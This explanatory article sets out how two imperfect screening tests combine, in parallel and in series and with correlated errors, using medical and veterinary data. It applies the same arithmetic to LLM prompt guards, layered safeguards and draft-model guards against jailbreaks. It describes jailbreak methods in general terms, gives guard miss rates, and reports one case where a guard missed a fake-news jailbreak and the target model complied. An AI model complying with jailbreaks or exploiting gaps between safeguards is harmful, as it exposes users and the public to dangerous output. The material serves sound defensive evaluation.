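# Combining imperfect screening tests in parallel and in series, and whether showing a prompt guard a draft reply lowers its miss rate

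## How two screening tests are combined, and what a prompt guard does

A screening test is a quick and fairly cheap check that sorts people into those who may have a disease and those who probably do not. Every such test makes mistakes, and doctors have long made up for a weak test by adding another. Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have a similar problem. They put a classifier called a guard in front of the model to stop harmful requests, but it misses some. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposed having a very small model write a few draft replies first, so that the guard can read them along with the prompt before the main model starts work.

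The question is then whether a guard that misses a harmful prompt will catch it after seeing a draft answer that takes little compute to produce. Doctors ask nearly the same question when they want to know how many of the patients missed by one test a second test will find. The arithmetic for the medical question is old and simple, and it provides a benchmark for judging the guard.

### Measuring a single test

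Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. A test with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 80 of every 100 ill people and misses the other 20, so its miss rate (the false-negative rate) is 0.20. A healthy person whom the test flags is a false positive. Measuring these rates requires knowing who is really ill, which in practice means using a more authoritative examination. Doctors used to call that examination the gold standard. According to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, the term "reference standard" has become more common because even the authoritative examination can be wrong.

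The positive predictive value is the probability that a positive result is right, or the share of flagged people who are ill. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who are healthy. Both change with prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the disease. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity, by contrast, as generally stable for a given test.

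The chance that a flagged person is ill can change a lot with how common the illness is. If a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 is given to 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, it flags 80 of the ill and 495 of the 9,900 healthy, so a flagged person has a 14% chance of being ill. If 1,000 of the 10,000 are ill, the same test flags 800 ill people and 450 healthy ones, and the chance rises to 64%.

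### Two tests and the rules for reading them

Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results, and a rule for combining the tests assigns a final verdict to each. This gives sixteen possible rules (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025, *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*). Most are useless, such as the rule that declares everybody ill. If both tests do better than chance, the only options worth considering are the either-positive rule, the both-positive rule, and relying on a single test.

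Under the either-positive rule, a person counts as positive if any test is positive. In medicine, this is also called the OR rule or "believe the positive". Under the both-positive rule, also called the AND rule or "believe the negative", a person counts as positive only if every test is positive.

To calculate how well each rule performs, we need to know how the two tests' errors are related. The usual assumption is conditional independence, which means that among ill people, one test's result does not help predict the other's, and the same is true among healthy people. Böttcher and his co-authors write that the medical literature relies on this assumption because it keeps the algebra simple and because manufacturers typically do not report how their test's results depend on those of other tests.

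Start with the either-positive rule. An ill person slips through only if test A misses and test B misses too. Under conditional independence the two miss rates multiply, and the product is the joint miss rate:

joint miss rate = (1 − sensitivity of A) × (1 − sensitivity of B)

combined sensitivity = 1 − joint miss rate

A healthy person, on the other hand, now has to get past both tests to be cleared:

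combined specificity = specificity of A × specificity of B

The both-positive rule is the mirror image. An ill person must test positive twice, and a healthy person causes a false alarm only if both tests err:

combined sensitivity = sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B

combined specificity = 1 − (1 − specificity of A) × (1 − specificity of B)

Let test A be the one above, with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95, and let test B have sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.98. The either-positive rule gives a joint miss rate of 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, hence a sensitivity of 0.94, with a specificity of 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. The both-positive rule gives a sensitivity of 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 and a specificity of 1 − 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.999. For 10,000 people of whom 100 are ill, the counts look like this (rounded to whole people):

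| | Ill people flagged | Ill people missed | Healthy people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A alone | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| Test B alone | 70 | 30 | 198 | 26% |
| Either-positive rule | 94 | 6 | 683 | 12% |
| Both-positive rule | 56 | 44 | 10 | 85% |

Adding test B to test A under the either-positive rule finds 14 more patients and produces 188 more false alarms, or about 13 false alarms for each extra patient. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from missing a patient and what happens to people after a false alarm. The both-positive rule nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses 44 of the 100 patients, more than twice as many as test A alone.

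Running two tests in parallel can also catch more cases without adding false alarms. Ohio State University's *Diagnostic Testing in Parallel*, a teaching page for veterinarians, gives an example from Johne's disease, a bacterial infection of cattle. Two ways of culturing the bacterium detect only 16.5% and 29.4% of infected cows, but neither flags healthy ones. Together they detect 41%, still with no false positives.

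Two limits, which *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* credits to Pepe, hold whether or not the tests are independent. The false-positive rate under the either-positive rule never exceeds the sum of the two separate rates, here 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, and the figure for independent tests, 0.069, is close to that limit. The sensitivity of the both-positive rule never drops below the sum of the two sensitivities minus one, here 0.50. The sensitivity of the either-positive rule can vary far more, falling from 0.94 if the tests are independent to 0.80 if test B finds only patients whom test A also finds.

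### The rule and the timing are separate choices

The words "parallel" and "series" cause confusion because people use them for different things. *Evaluation of Two PCR Tests for Coxiella burnetii Detection*, a study of French dairy herds, uses them for rules for combining results. Under "parallel reading" the combined result is positive if either test is positive, and under "serial reading" it is positive only if both are. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) use them for the timing of tests. In parallel testing everybody takes every test, while in serial testing the result of an early test decides whether a person takes a later one.

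Each rule can be used with either timing. Under the either-positive rule, a clinic can give test A to everyone and test B only to those who tested negative, since anyone positive on test A counts as positive whatever test B shows. Under the both-positive rule, it can give test B only to those who tested positive on test A. The radiology reference site Radiopaedia lists the formulas for all four arrangements, and each rule has the same sensitivity and specificity under both timings.

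Running the tests in sequence, instead of giving everyone both, reduces the number of tests needed. Giving both tests to all 10,000 people takes 20,000 tests. Running test A first and applying the both-positive rule takes 10,575, because only the 575 people whom test A flags go on to test B. The either-positive rule saves much less, because the 9,425 people who are negative on test A still need test B, for a total of 19,425. So it makes sense that health programmes often run the both-positive rule in sequence. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on neglected tropical diseases, describes the common pattern of a highly sensitive test for everyone followed by a highly specific one for the people it flags. The second test can be slow and expensive because few people take it.

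Surveys that used blood tests to estimate how many people had been infected with COVID-19 show that the rule for combining two results does not depend on whether the tests are run in parallel or in sequence. Böttcher and colleagues report that a nationwide survey in Slovenia ran two tests in parallel and required both to be positive. A survey in Norrbotten County in Sweden also required both to be positive but ran the tests in sequence, and a survey in three South African communities ran two tests in parallel and accepted a positive result on either.

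The Ohio State University page mixes the vocabularies in one example. It uses "parallel testing" for a scheme that applies the either-positive rule one test at a time, usually giving the second test only to animals that were negative on the first. In a group of 1,000 animals with 100 infected, a test with 65% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 65 of the infected and raises 90 false alarms. A better test (90% on both measures), applied to the 845 negatives, finds 31 more and adds 81 false alarms. The overall sensitivity is 96% and the specificity is 81%.

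Engineers who protect language models, by contrast, tend to speak of layers in series. The layers do run one after another, but they follow the either-positive rule, since any one of them can block a prompt. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) makes explicit that such a stack admits a prompt only if every layer admits it. Engineers also speak of defence-in-depth, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as multiple layers of "independent safeguards", so that others remain if one fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice does no harm if the next slice covers it.

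The case for stacking layers is based on the multiplication in the worked example. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, applies it to real figures for AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as deleting files. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. If their errors are independent, about 1.4% of these actions get past both. Adding layers also increases false alarms, because a false alarm from any layer counts as one for the whole stack.

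Some sequences of classifiers work differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic in which a lightweight classifier screens all conversations and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system refuses only if the stronger classifier agrees, so this is the both-positive rule, run in sequence for the same reason as in medicine. In one version, only about a tenth of the traffic needed the second, more compute-intensive check. This cascade and an ordinary stack of guards look alike on a diagram, but they differ in what happens after the first classifier flags a conversation.

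The timing of the two tests can be treated as purely a question of resources only if the earlier test does not change the material the later one examines. Some safeguards rewrite the prompt or add text to it, and Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that the next layer then examines something different from what the user sent.

### Jailbreaks and the guards against them

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for building weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to answer such a request anyway. It may disguise the request with a role-play, a fictional frame, an encoding or a string of odd characters that a computer search has found to work. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 prompts to eight models whose weights anyone can download, first plainly and then reworked with eleven known jailbreak techniques.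 The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The rise was about 21 percentage points among the three smallest models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it, possibly because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak or did not understand the disguised request.

The target model is the language model that the guard protects and that answers the user. It is usually large and costly to run. One target model in Cai and his co-authors' experiments had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), while the smallest model that wrote drafts had 125 million. The target model is also trained to refuse some prompts, so it may still refuse one that gets past the guard.

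A prompt-only guard judges the prompt before the target model runs. If it flags the prompt, the user gets a refusal and the operator saves the cost of an answer. Its weakness is that it can use only the prompt to make its judgment. Cai and colleagues give the example of a long jailbreak that asks for a fake news story designed to spread panic. LlamaGuard 2, a guard built by fine-tuning a Llama language model, rated the prompt safe, and the target model then replied with numbered instructions for writing one. Against AutoDAN, an automated method of writing jailbreaks, LlamaGuard 2 caught 71.6% of the prompts aimed at the 70-billion-parameter model, a miss rate of 28.4%.

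A reply guard judges the prompt together with the target model's reply. It can be the same classifier as the prompt guard. The guard models that *UniGuard* (2026) lists as widely used, including Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, classify both user prompts and model replies. In the fake-news example, LlamaGuard 2 flagged the exchange once it was given the reply. However, the target model must use considerable compute to generate a reply before the guard can judge it, although some systems check the reply during generation. Anthropic's help page for its Claude Fable 5 models has separate billing rules for requests blocked before the model responds and requests blocked midstream. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI uses classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer during generation.

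Before the target model runs, a draft guard judges the prompt together with replies that a small model has written. This relies on transfer, the tendency of a jailbreak written for one model to work on another. A prompt that draws a harmful answer from the target model may also draw one from the small model, which gives the guard a harmful draft to recognise.

In screening terms, a harmful prompt is a case, even if the target model would have refused it anyway. A guard that clears a harmful prompt has missed a case, and a harmless prompt that the guard blocks is a false positive. Like medical tests, guards need a reference standard, but theirs is often less reliable because another language model frequently decides whether a reply was harmful. Maple and colleagues found that their language-model judges tended to label safe replies as unsafe. A positive result does not always lead to a refusal.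 According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, when a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system hands the request to a model that is less capable in biology.

Prevalence matters at least as much here as in medicine, since most people who use a chatbot are not attacking it. Cai and colleagues measured a specificity of 0.98 for LlamaGuard 2 as a prompt-only guard. If one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak and the guard catches 71.6% of them, then out of a million prompts it would stop 716 jailbreaks and miss 284. It would also block 19,980 harmless prompts, so fewer than 4% of its blocks would be correct. Adding an independent guard with the same specificity under the either-positive rule would roughly double the harmless blocks, to about 39,600. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Anthropic's live traffic flagged 0.05% of it,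 or 500 in a million, rightly or wrongly. Operators sometimes accept more false positives on purpose. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater hacking ability, and that the classifiers will still block some harmless uses as a result.

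## What happens when two tests miss the same cases

Multiplying the miss rates of tests A and B, 0.20 and 0.30, gave a joint miss rate of 0.06. That is right only if test B also misses 30% of the sick patients test A misses. Often it misses more of them, because the same thing can make an illness hard for both tests to detect, for example when an infection is very early. The joint miss rate is then higher than 0.06, and the formula needs an extra term.

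### The joint miss rate when errors are correlated

If the errors are independent, 100 ill people divide like this:

| | Test B flags | Test B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A flags | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Test A misses | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Suppose that both tests in fact miss 15 people, nine more than the table shows. The totals cannot move, since they are just the sensitivities and miss rates of the two tests. So each of the two cells for people whom only one test misses must lose nine, and the cell for people whom both tests flag must gain nine. The top row becomes 65 and 15, and the row below it 5 and 15. A single number, nine people in 100 or 0.09, describes the whole departure from independence. Statisticians call it the covariance:

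joint miss rate = (miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + covariance

It is hard to tell whether a covariance is large, because the possible range depends on how often the tests err. The error correlation, phi, puts it on a more familiar scale:

phi = covariance ÷ √(miss rate of A × sensitivity of A × miss rate of B × sensitivity of B)

Turning this round gives the joint miss rate in terms of phi:

joint miss rate = (miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + phi × √(miss rate of A × sensitivity of A × miss rate of B × sensitivity of B)

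For tests A and B, the square root is 0.183. If phi is 0.5, the covariance is 0.092 and the joint miss rate is 0.152, so both tests miss about 15 ill people in 100, instead of the 6 they would both miss if phi were 0.

A clinic that already uses test A mostly wants to know what share of test A's misses test B will catch. That share is one minus the ratio of the joint miss rate to test A's miss rate. If the two tests miss cases independently, it is 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 70%, which equals test B's sensitivity. If phi is 0.5, it falls to 24%.

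| Phi among ill people | Joint miss rate | Combined sensitivity, either-positive rule | Share of test A's misses that test B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.940 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.106 | 0.894 | 47% |
| 0.50 | 0.152 | 0.848 | 24% |
| 0.76 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0% |

Test B is still as good a test in the lower rows, where it flags 70% of all ill people as before. But with phi at 0.5, it flags 81% of the ill people test A found and only 24% of those test A missed. In *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) describe the general pattern, in which positive dependence between two tests makes the second more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative.

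The table stops at 0.76 because phi cannot go any higher for these two tests. Since the joint miss rate cannot exceed test A's own 0.20, the covariance is at most 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14, and 0.14 ÷ 0.183 is 0.76. In general, if test A has the lower miss rate:

highest possible phi = √[(miss rate of A ÷ sensitivity of A) ÷ (miss rate of B ÷ sensitivity of B)]

Phi can reach 1 only if the two tests have equal miss rates, because otherwise the test that misses more must miss some cases that the other catches. The further apart the miss rates are, the lower the maximum phi. If test A missed 5% of cases and test B missed 30%, the maximum would be 0.35, and even that value would mean that test B caught none of the cases test A missed.

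Phi is negative when each test tends to catch the cases the other misses. For tests A and B, its lower limit is −0.33, at which the two tests never miss the same ill person.

### What correlation does to each rule

Healthy people have a covariance of their own, which measures how far the two tests raise false alarms on the same people. It need not resemble the covariance among the ill. Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of blood tests in sheep, give the formulas for both rules. For the either-positive rule they are:

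combined sensitivity = 1 − (miss rate of A × miss rate of B + covariance among the ill)

combined specificity = specificity of A × specificity of B + covariance among the healthy

For the both-positive rule:

combined sensitivity = sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B + covariance among the ill

combined specificity = 1 − [(1 − specificity of A) × (1 − specificity of B) + covariance among the healthy]

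Under the either-positive rule, correlated misses lower sensitivity, while correlated false alarms raise specificity because two false alarms on the same healthy person count only once. The both-positive rule reverses both effects. Correlated misses raise sensitivity, because if one test flags an ill person, the other is more likely to flag them too. Correlated false alarms lower specificity, because if one test wrongly flags a healthy person, the other is more likely to make the same mistake.

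With the specificities from before (0.95 and 0.98) and phi at 0.5 in both groups, the counts for 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, change as follows:

| | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-positive rule, independent errors | 94 | 683 | 12% |
| Either-positive rule, phi 0.5 | 85 | 532 | 14% |
| Both-positive rule, independent errors | 56 | 10 | 85% |
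| Both-positive rule, phi 0.5 | 65 | 161 | 29% |

The both-positive rule was appealing only because it produced almost no false alarms, and it now produces sixteen times as many. The increase is easy to overlook because the rule's specificity falls only from 0.999 to 0.984.

How well the either-positive rule performs depends heavily on whether the false alarms are correlated as well as the misses. In the second row of the table, where both are correlated, the rule finds 5 more patients than test A alone and adds 37 false alarms, or about 8 per extra patient. That is a better ratio than the 13 per extra patient under independence, although test B adds far fewer patients. If only the misses are correlated, test B still adds only 5 patients but raises 188 more false alarms, about 39 per extra patient.

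Real tests can be close to that unfavourable case. In *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests*, Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues (1994) compared thyroid tests in 441 people with normal thyroids, 149 with overactive ones and 112 with underactive ones. One pair of tests measured the total amount of the hormone triiodothyronine in the blood and the "free" part of it. The two levels had a correlation of 0.81 among patients with an underactive thyroid and 0.28 among healthy people. They attribute the difference to patients getting worse and recovering, which moves both levels up and down together, whereas healthy people differ from one another only within the normal range.

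The free-hormone test alone found 77.6% of the patients with an underactive thyroid and the total-hormone test 67.0%. Under the either-positive rule, independence predicted a combined sensitivity of 92.4%, but the pair reached only 82.6%. So the extra test gained about 5 percentage points instead of 15. The combined specificity was 90.5%, almost exactly what independence predicted. (The 0.81 is a correlation between hormone levels. Once each level becomes a yes or a no, phi among the patients works out at about 0.5.)

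Under the both-positive rule, the same pair had a sensitivity of 61.7%, against the 51.6% predicted by assuming independence, and a specificity of 98.6%, against 99.8%. Because sensitivity was higher than predicted and specificity only slightly lower, Chiecchio and colleagues had expected positive results to be more trustworthy than the independence formula implied, but they were less so. With 81 healthy people for every patient, the chance that a flagged person was ill was 73.5% assuming independence and 35.1% using the measured results. The predicted rate of false alarms on both tests was 0.2% of healthy people, and the measured rate was 1.4%. In a group of 441 that is about six people instead of one, so the 35.1% estimate is rough, with an interval from 22.6% to 62.4%. Still, it casts doubt on the paper's rule of thumb, which is to give up the independence assumption if the correlation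 exceeds 0.3 or the single tests have a sensitivity or specificity below 95%. The correlation and specificities in the healthy group were within those limits.

Dendukuri (1998), in *Bayesian Approaches To Modeling The Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, adapts a textbook example. A hospital uses two kidney tests to look for disease of the kidney's arteries in patients with high blood pressure, and operates on those who are positive on both. One patient in ten has the disease. If the tests' errors were independent, 76 of every 1,000 patients would be positive on both, 66 of them ill and 10 healthy. In the example's figures for the two tests together, 141 are positive on both, 69 of them ill and 72 healthy. Dendukuri points out that the cost nearly doubles. Perhaps worse, about half of the operations are on people without the disease.

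### Nine infected salmon

The manual page for *rsu.dxtest*, a function in the epiR statistics package that computes combined sensitivity and specificity, has a worked example with raw counts. It comes from a veterinary textbook by Dohoo, Martin and Stryhn and concerns infectious salmon anaemia, a disease of farmed fish. Two tests, a fluorescent antibody test and a PCR test (which detects genetic material), give these results for 176 fish known to be infected:

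| | Antibody test positive | Antibody test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR positive | 134 | 29 | 163 |
| PCR negative | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 138 | 38 | 176 |

Of the 176 infected fish, the antibody test detects 138, a sensitivity of 0.784, and the PCR test detects 163, a sensitivity of 0.926. Both tests are positive in 134 fish, a share of 0.761. If the tests were independent, that share would be the product of their sensitivities, 0.726. The difference, 0.035, is the covariance. If a fish counts as positive when either test is positive, independent tests would have a combined sensitivity of 1 − 0.216 × 0.074 = 0.984. Subtracting the covariance gives 0.949, which matches the direct count of 167 fish out of 176 with at least one positive test.

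The manual calls this covariance small, and it is small relative to the sensitivities. Under the either-positive rule, though, it should be compared with the predicted joint miss rate, which is only 0.016. If the tests were independent, about 3 infected fish would be expected to escape both, but 9 did. The antibody test catches 78% of infected fish overall, but it caught only 4 of the 13 (31%) that the PCR test missed. Phi is 0.33, and the highest possible value for this pair is 0.54.

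Among 574 uninfected fish, the antibody test was wrongly positive in 28 and the PCR test in 12, and no fish was wrongly positive on both. The covariance is about −0.001, effectively zero, and the two tests together produce 40 false alarms. A farm that adds the antibody test to the PCR test finds 4 more infected fish and wrongly flags 28 more healthy ones. If the tests' errors were independent, it would have found about 10 more infected fish instead of 4, with nearly the same number of false alarms.

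In another example on the page, three blood tests for brucellosis in dogs have strongly correlated false alarms. Under the either-positive rule, the three together would wrongly flag about 26% of uninfected dogs if their errors were independent. With the correlations included, the figure is about 13%.

### Cases that are hard for every test

Two tests can miss the same patients without influencing each other if some patients are harder than others for both tests to detect.

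Suppose that half of the ill people are easy cases, which each test catches 98% of the time, and half are hard cases, which each test catches 50% of the time. Each test then has an overall sensitivity of 0.74 and a miss rate of 0.26. Suppose also that the tests are independent within each half. Both miss an easy case with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 and a hard case with probability 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The average is 0.125, so both tests miss 12.5% of ill people. Someone who knew only the overall miss rates and assumed independence would have predicted 0.26 × 0.26, or 6.8%.

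This happens because the first test leaves mostly hard cases. Of every 100 ill people it misses 26, and 25 of these are hard cases, so the second test catches only about half of them instead of 74%. A third test of the same kind also catches only about half of the cases that remain, because nearly all of them are hard. After three tests, 6.3% of ill people remain undetected, compared with the 1.8% expected if the tests were independent.

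For two groups the covariance has a simple form:

covariance = share of easy cases × share of hard cases × (drop in A's sensitivity from easy to hard) × (drop in B's sensitivity from easy to hard)

In this example, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.058, which matches the gap between 12.5% and 6.8% apart from rounding, and phi is 0.30. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) derives how the covariance depends on this product, and finds that it is largest when a hidden split into two groups has a very strong effect on both tests.

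The covariance is large only when both drops are large, because the two are multiplied together. If each test caught 84% of the easy cases and 64% of the hard ones, its overall sensitivity would still be 0.74, but the covariance would be only 0.01 and the joint miss rate 7.8%. This fits with the same paper's simulations, in which ignoring the dependence usually did little harm to estimates of test accuracy, even when the hidden feature had a moderate effect.

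Which cases a second test misses can matter as much as how many it misses. If test B catches test A's hard cases as often as its easy ones, test B's drop is zero and so is the covariance. If test B instead catches 98% of the people whom test A finds hard and 50% of those whom test A finds easy, only 1% of ill people are missed by both tests, although each test still has a sensitivity of 0.74.

Severity of illness is a common source of hard cases. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) gives the example of looking for a parasite in a stool sample under a microscope. A badly infected patient has more parasites, so the technician is more likely to see one. If severity also affects a second test, the two will tend to miss the same mildly infected people. Dendukuri's thesis lists other sources: two tests that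 rely on the same biological process, two questionnaires with overlapping items, and the same test given twice, such as a repeated stool test for bowel cancer.

The sheep study by Mathevon and colleagues offers some evidence that the biological process matters. They gave 1,197 apparently healthy sheep two blood tests for antibodies against the bacterium that causes paratuberculosis, and a test for the bacterium's DNA in the faeces. The antibody tests had sensitivities of only about 17% and 18%, and the DNA test had 47.5%. A statistical model that treated the antibody tests as independent fitted the results far worse than one that allowed for shared misses. The best model included no shared misses between the antibody tests and the DNA test, but it did include some dependence among all three in their false alarms. These findings are inferred from the pattern of results, because nobody knew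 which sheep were infected. The salmon example also shows that two tests with different methods can still miss the same animals.

### How the statistics developed

Doctors who combine test results often use Bayes' theorem one result at a time. They start with the odds that the patient is ill and multiply them by each result's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that result is among the ill than among the healthy. For tests A and B, the ratios for a positive result are 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 and 0.70 ÷ 0.02 = 35. Two positive results therefore multiply the odds by 560, which raises a patient's chance of illness from 1% to 85%. If phi is 0.5 in both groups, the correct multiplier is only about 40 and the chance is 29%, because part of the information from test B has already been counted with test A.

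In 1978, Fryback examined how to apply Bayes' theorem to dependent results. According to Fanshawe and colleagues, Fryback also suggested using the dependence to decide the order in which to give the tests. Politser's *Reliability, Decision Rules, and the Value of Repeated Tests* (1982) explored numerically how the performance of the either-positive and both-positive rules changes as the correlation grows.

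Dendukuri and Joseph credit Vacek with the 1985 formulas for all the combinations of two test results, which use one covariance for ill people and another for healthy people. This section uses the same form, and later statisticians have mostly kept it. Because the covariance has known limits, someone who doesn't know its value can still work out the best and worst cases.

In *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) calculated how large the covariances are in practice, using published data on toxoplasmosis and brucellosis in pigs and Johne's disease in cattle. They also showed how the covariance relates to kappa, which many researchers already reported and which measures how far two tests agree beyond chance. A companion paper, *Log-linear and logistic modeling of dependence among diagnostic tests*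 (2000), describes the dependence between the sensitivities of the blood tests for these three diseases as moderate to high. The researchers chose these diseases partly because each animal's true status was known and partly because earlier work had found such dependence there, so the results do not show how common it is.

Dendukuri and Joseph studied the harder case where nobody knows who is ill. They used data from 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada tested for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. A stool examination was positive in 40 of them and a blood test in 125, so the apparent infection rate was 25% by the first test and 77% by the second. Two yes-or-no tests yield only three independent numbers, but there are seven unknowns: the infection rate, two sensitivities, two specificities and two covariances. Infinitely many combinations of these fit the data equally well. Earlier methods that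 allowed for dependence needed at least four different tests to avoid this problem.

Dendukuri and Joseph added outside knowledge by asking specialists in tropical disease for plausible ranges for the sensitivities and specificities. They let the covariances take any positive value within their limits and used Bayesian statistics to find the most credible combinations. Allowing for dependence raised the estimated infection rate from 76% to 85% and lowered the estimated sensitivity of both tests, from 0.31 to 0.27 for the stool examination and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the blood test. These changes make sense because an analysis that assumes independence counts agreement between two tests as evidence that both are right, even when they are wrong together. The estimates remained imprecise, with an infection rate anywhere from 54% to 99%. Testing more refugees would not have solved this, because,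 as Dendukuri and Joseph note, the outside knowledge still influences the results even with an infinitely large sample.

### Why separate studies cannot reveal the correlation

Most published sensitivities come from studies of a single test. One study might report that test A misses 20 of 100 ill people, and another, with different patients, that test B misses 30 of 100. These are the totals at the edges of the first table in this section, and they are consistent with any number of joint misses from 0 to 20. Larger studies would estimate the 20 and the 30 more precisely but would not narrow that range. Similarly, the miss rates of the two language model safeguards in Yang's example, 13.4% and 10.5%, allow a joint miss rate anywhere from zero to 10.5%.

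To find the correlation, researchers must give both tests to the same people, establish which of them are ill, and publish the four counts, as in the salmon table. Fanshawe and colleagues note that studies that give several tests to the same patients do not always report these figures. Some study designs cannot produce them. If a clinic gives test B only to people who were positive on test A, researchers cannot learn how test B would have done on the cases test A missed. If it gives everyone both tests but gives the definitive examination only to people with a positive result, researchers cannot count the ill people whom both tests missed. When the correlation is missing, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with a range of values to see how much the result changes.

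For COVID-19, the combined sensitivity of two tests can depend a good deal on whether they miss the same people. Pokharel and colleagues built a web tool, which health ministries have used, to compare ways of combining a rapid antigen test with a laboratory PCR test. They assumed sensitivities of 70% for the rapid test and 90% for the PCR test. Among 20,000 infected people, the PCR test alone finds 18,000, and adding the rapid test under the either-positive rule raises the number to 19,400, a sensitivity of 97%. That calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the amount of virus a person carries doesn't affect either result, but a low amount could make an infected person hard for both tests to detect. If the rapid test found nobody whom the PCR test had missed, the total would stay at 18,000. The tool lets users enter a dependence between the tests if they have reliable data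 on it.

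## The same evidence examined twice

The simplest second test is a repeat of the first. A repeat can catch a cancer that the first test missed by chance, for example because the tumour was not bleeding that day, but it doesn't help if the cause of the miss is still there. How much a repeat adds therefore depends on how many misses are due to chance. The same is true for a guard that reads several drafts from one small model. There are good medical data on how much a second look adds, from repeated stool tests and from mammograms read by two people.

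### Repeating a stool test for bowel cancer

The faecal immunochemical test, or FIT, measures blood in a stool sample, and doctors use it to decide which patients need a bowel examination. The usual threshold for a positive result is 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed results from 1,309 adults with bowel symptoms who took the test twice in Oxford between 2017 and 2020. According to hospital records, ten had bowel cancer.

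| First test | Second test | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 8 | 63 |
| Positive | Negative | 1 | 66 |
| Negative | Positive | 0 | 48 |
| Negative | Negative | 1 | 1,122 |

The first test found nine of the ten cancers and cleared 1,170 of the 1,299 patients without cancer, which gives a sensitivity of 0.900 and a specificity of 0.901. If the two tests' errors were independent, a repeat under the either-positive rule would be expected to raise sensitivity to 0.990 and lower specificity to 0.811. Sensitivity instead stayed at 0.900, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. Specificity fell only to 0.864, because more than half of the second test's false positives were in patients the first test had already flagged. The repeat added 48 false positives, compared with about 116 expected under independence.

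Phi was 0.667 among the patients with cancer and 0.479 among the others. The 0.667 isn't strong evidence that a repeated test misses the same cancers, because it depends on one patient. The first test missed one cancer and the second missed two, and 0.667 is the highest phi possible with those miss rates. If the second test had caught the cancer that the first missed, the combined sensitivity would have been 100% and phi would have been −0.11.

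Ten cancers are too few to show whether the tests' misses overlap. The 95% confidence interval for the combined sensitivity runs from 0.596 to 0.982. The prediction of 0.990 is hardly more certain, with an interval from 0.643 to 0.995, because it is based on the same ten patients. The figures for people without cancer are much more precise. The interval for the combined specificity is 0.844 to 0.881, well above the 0.811 that independence predicted, so the false alarms clearly overlap.

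Hospital records are also an imperfect reference standard. If nobody diagnosed a patient's cancer, a correct positive FIT counts as a false alarm. Fanshawe and colleagues adjusted for this with a Bayesian model, assuming that every recorded cancer was real, that the records contained most cancers but not all, and that the two tests were equally accurate. The adjustment barely changed specificity. The adjusted sensitivity was 0.817 for one test and 0.890 for two, and phi among the patients with cancer was 0.562, with a 95% credible interval from 0.071 to 0.925.

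In the adjusted figures, a repeat test catches about 40% of the cancers that one test misses, compared with none before the adjustment. Correcting the records accounts for only part of that change. The model also treats the two tests as equally sensitive, although the first found nine cancers and the second eight. It therefore starts from 17 positive results out of 20, or 0.85, which leaves more missed cancers for the repeat to find. Fanshawe and colleagues call the adjusted results illustrative because they depend on the model's assumptions about the records.

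Gerrard, Maeda and colleagues (2023) studied more cancers in *Double faecal immunochemical testing in patients with symptoms suspicious of colorectal cancer*. They posted two test kits to patients in south-east Scotland whose doctors had referred them urgently. Of the 2,637 who returned both kits and had a bowel examination regardless of the results, 88 had cancer. The first test missed six of these cancers, and the second caught three of the six. Using both tests raised sensitivity from 93.2% to 96.6% but lowered specificity from 78.6% to 71.2%, adding about 63 false alarms for each extra cancer found.

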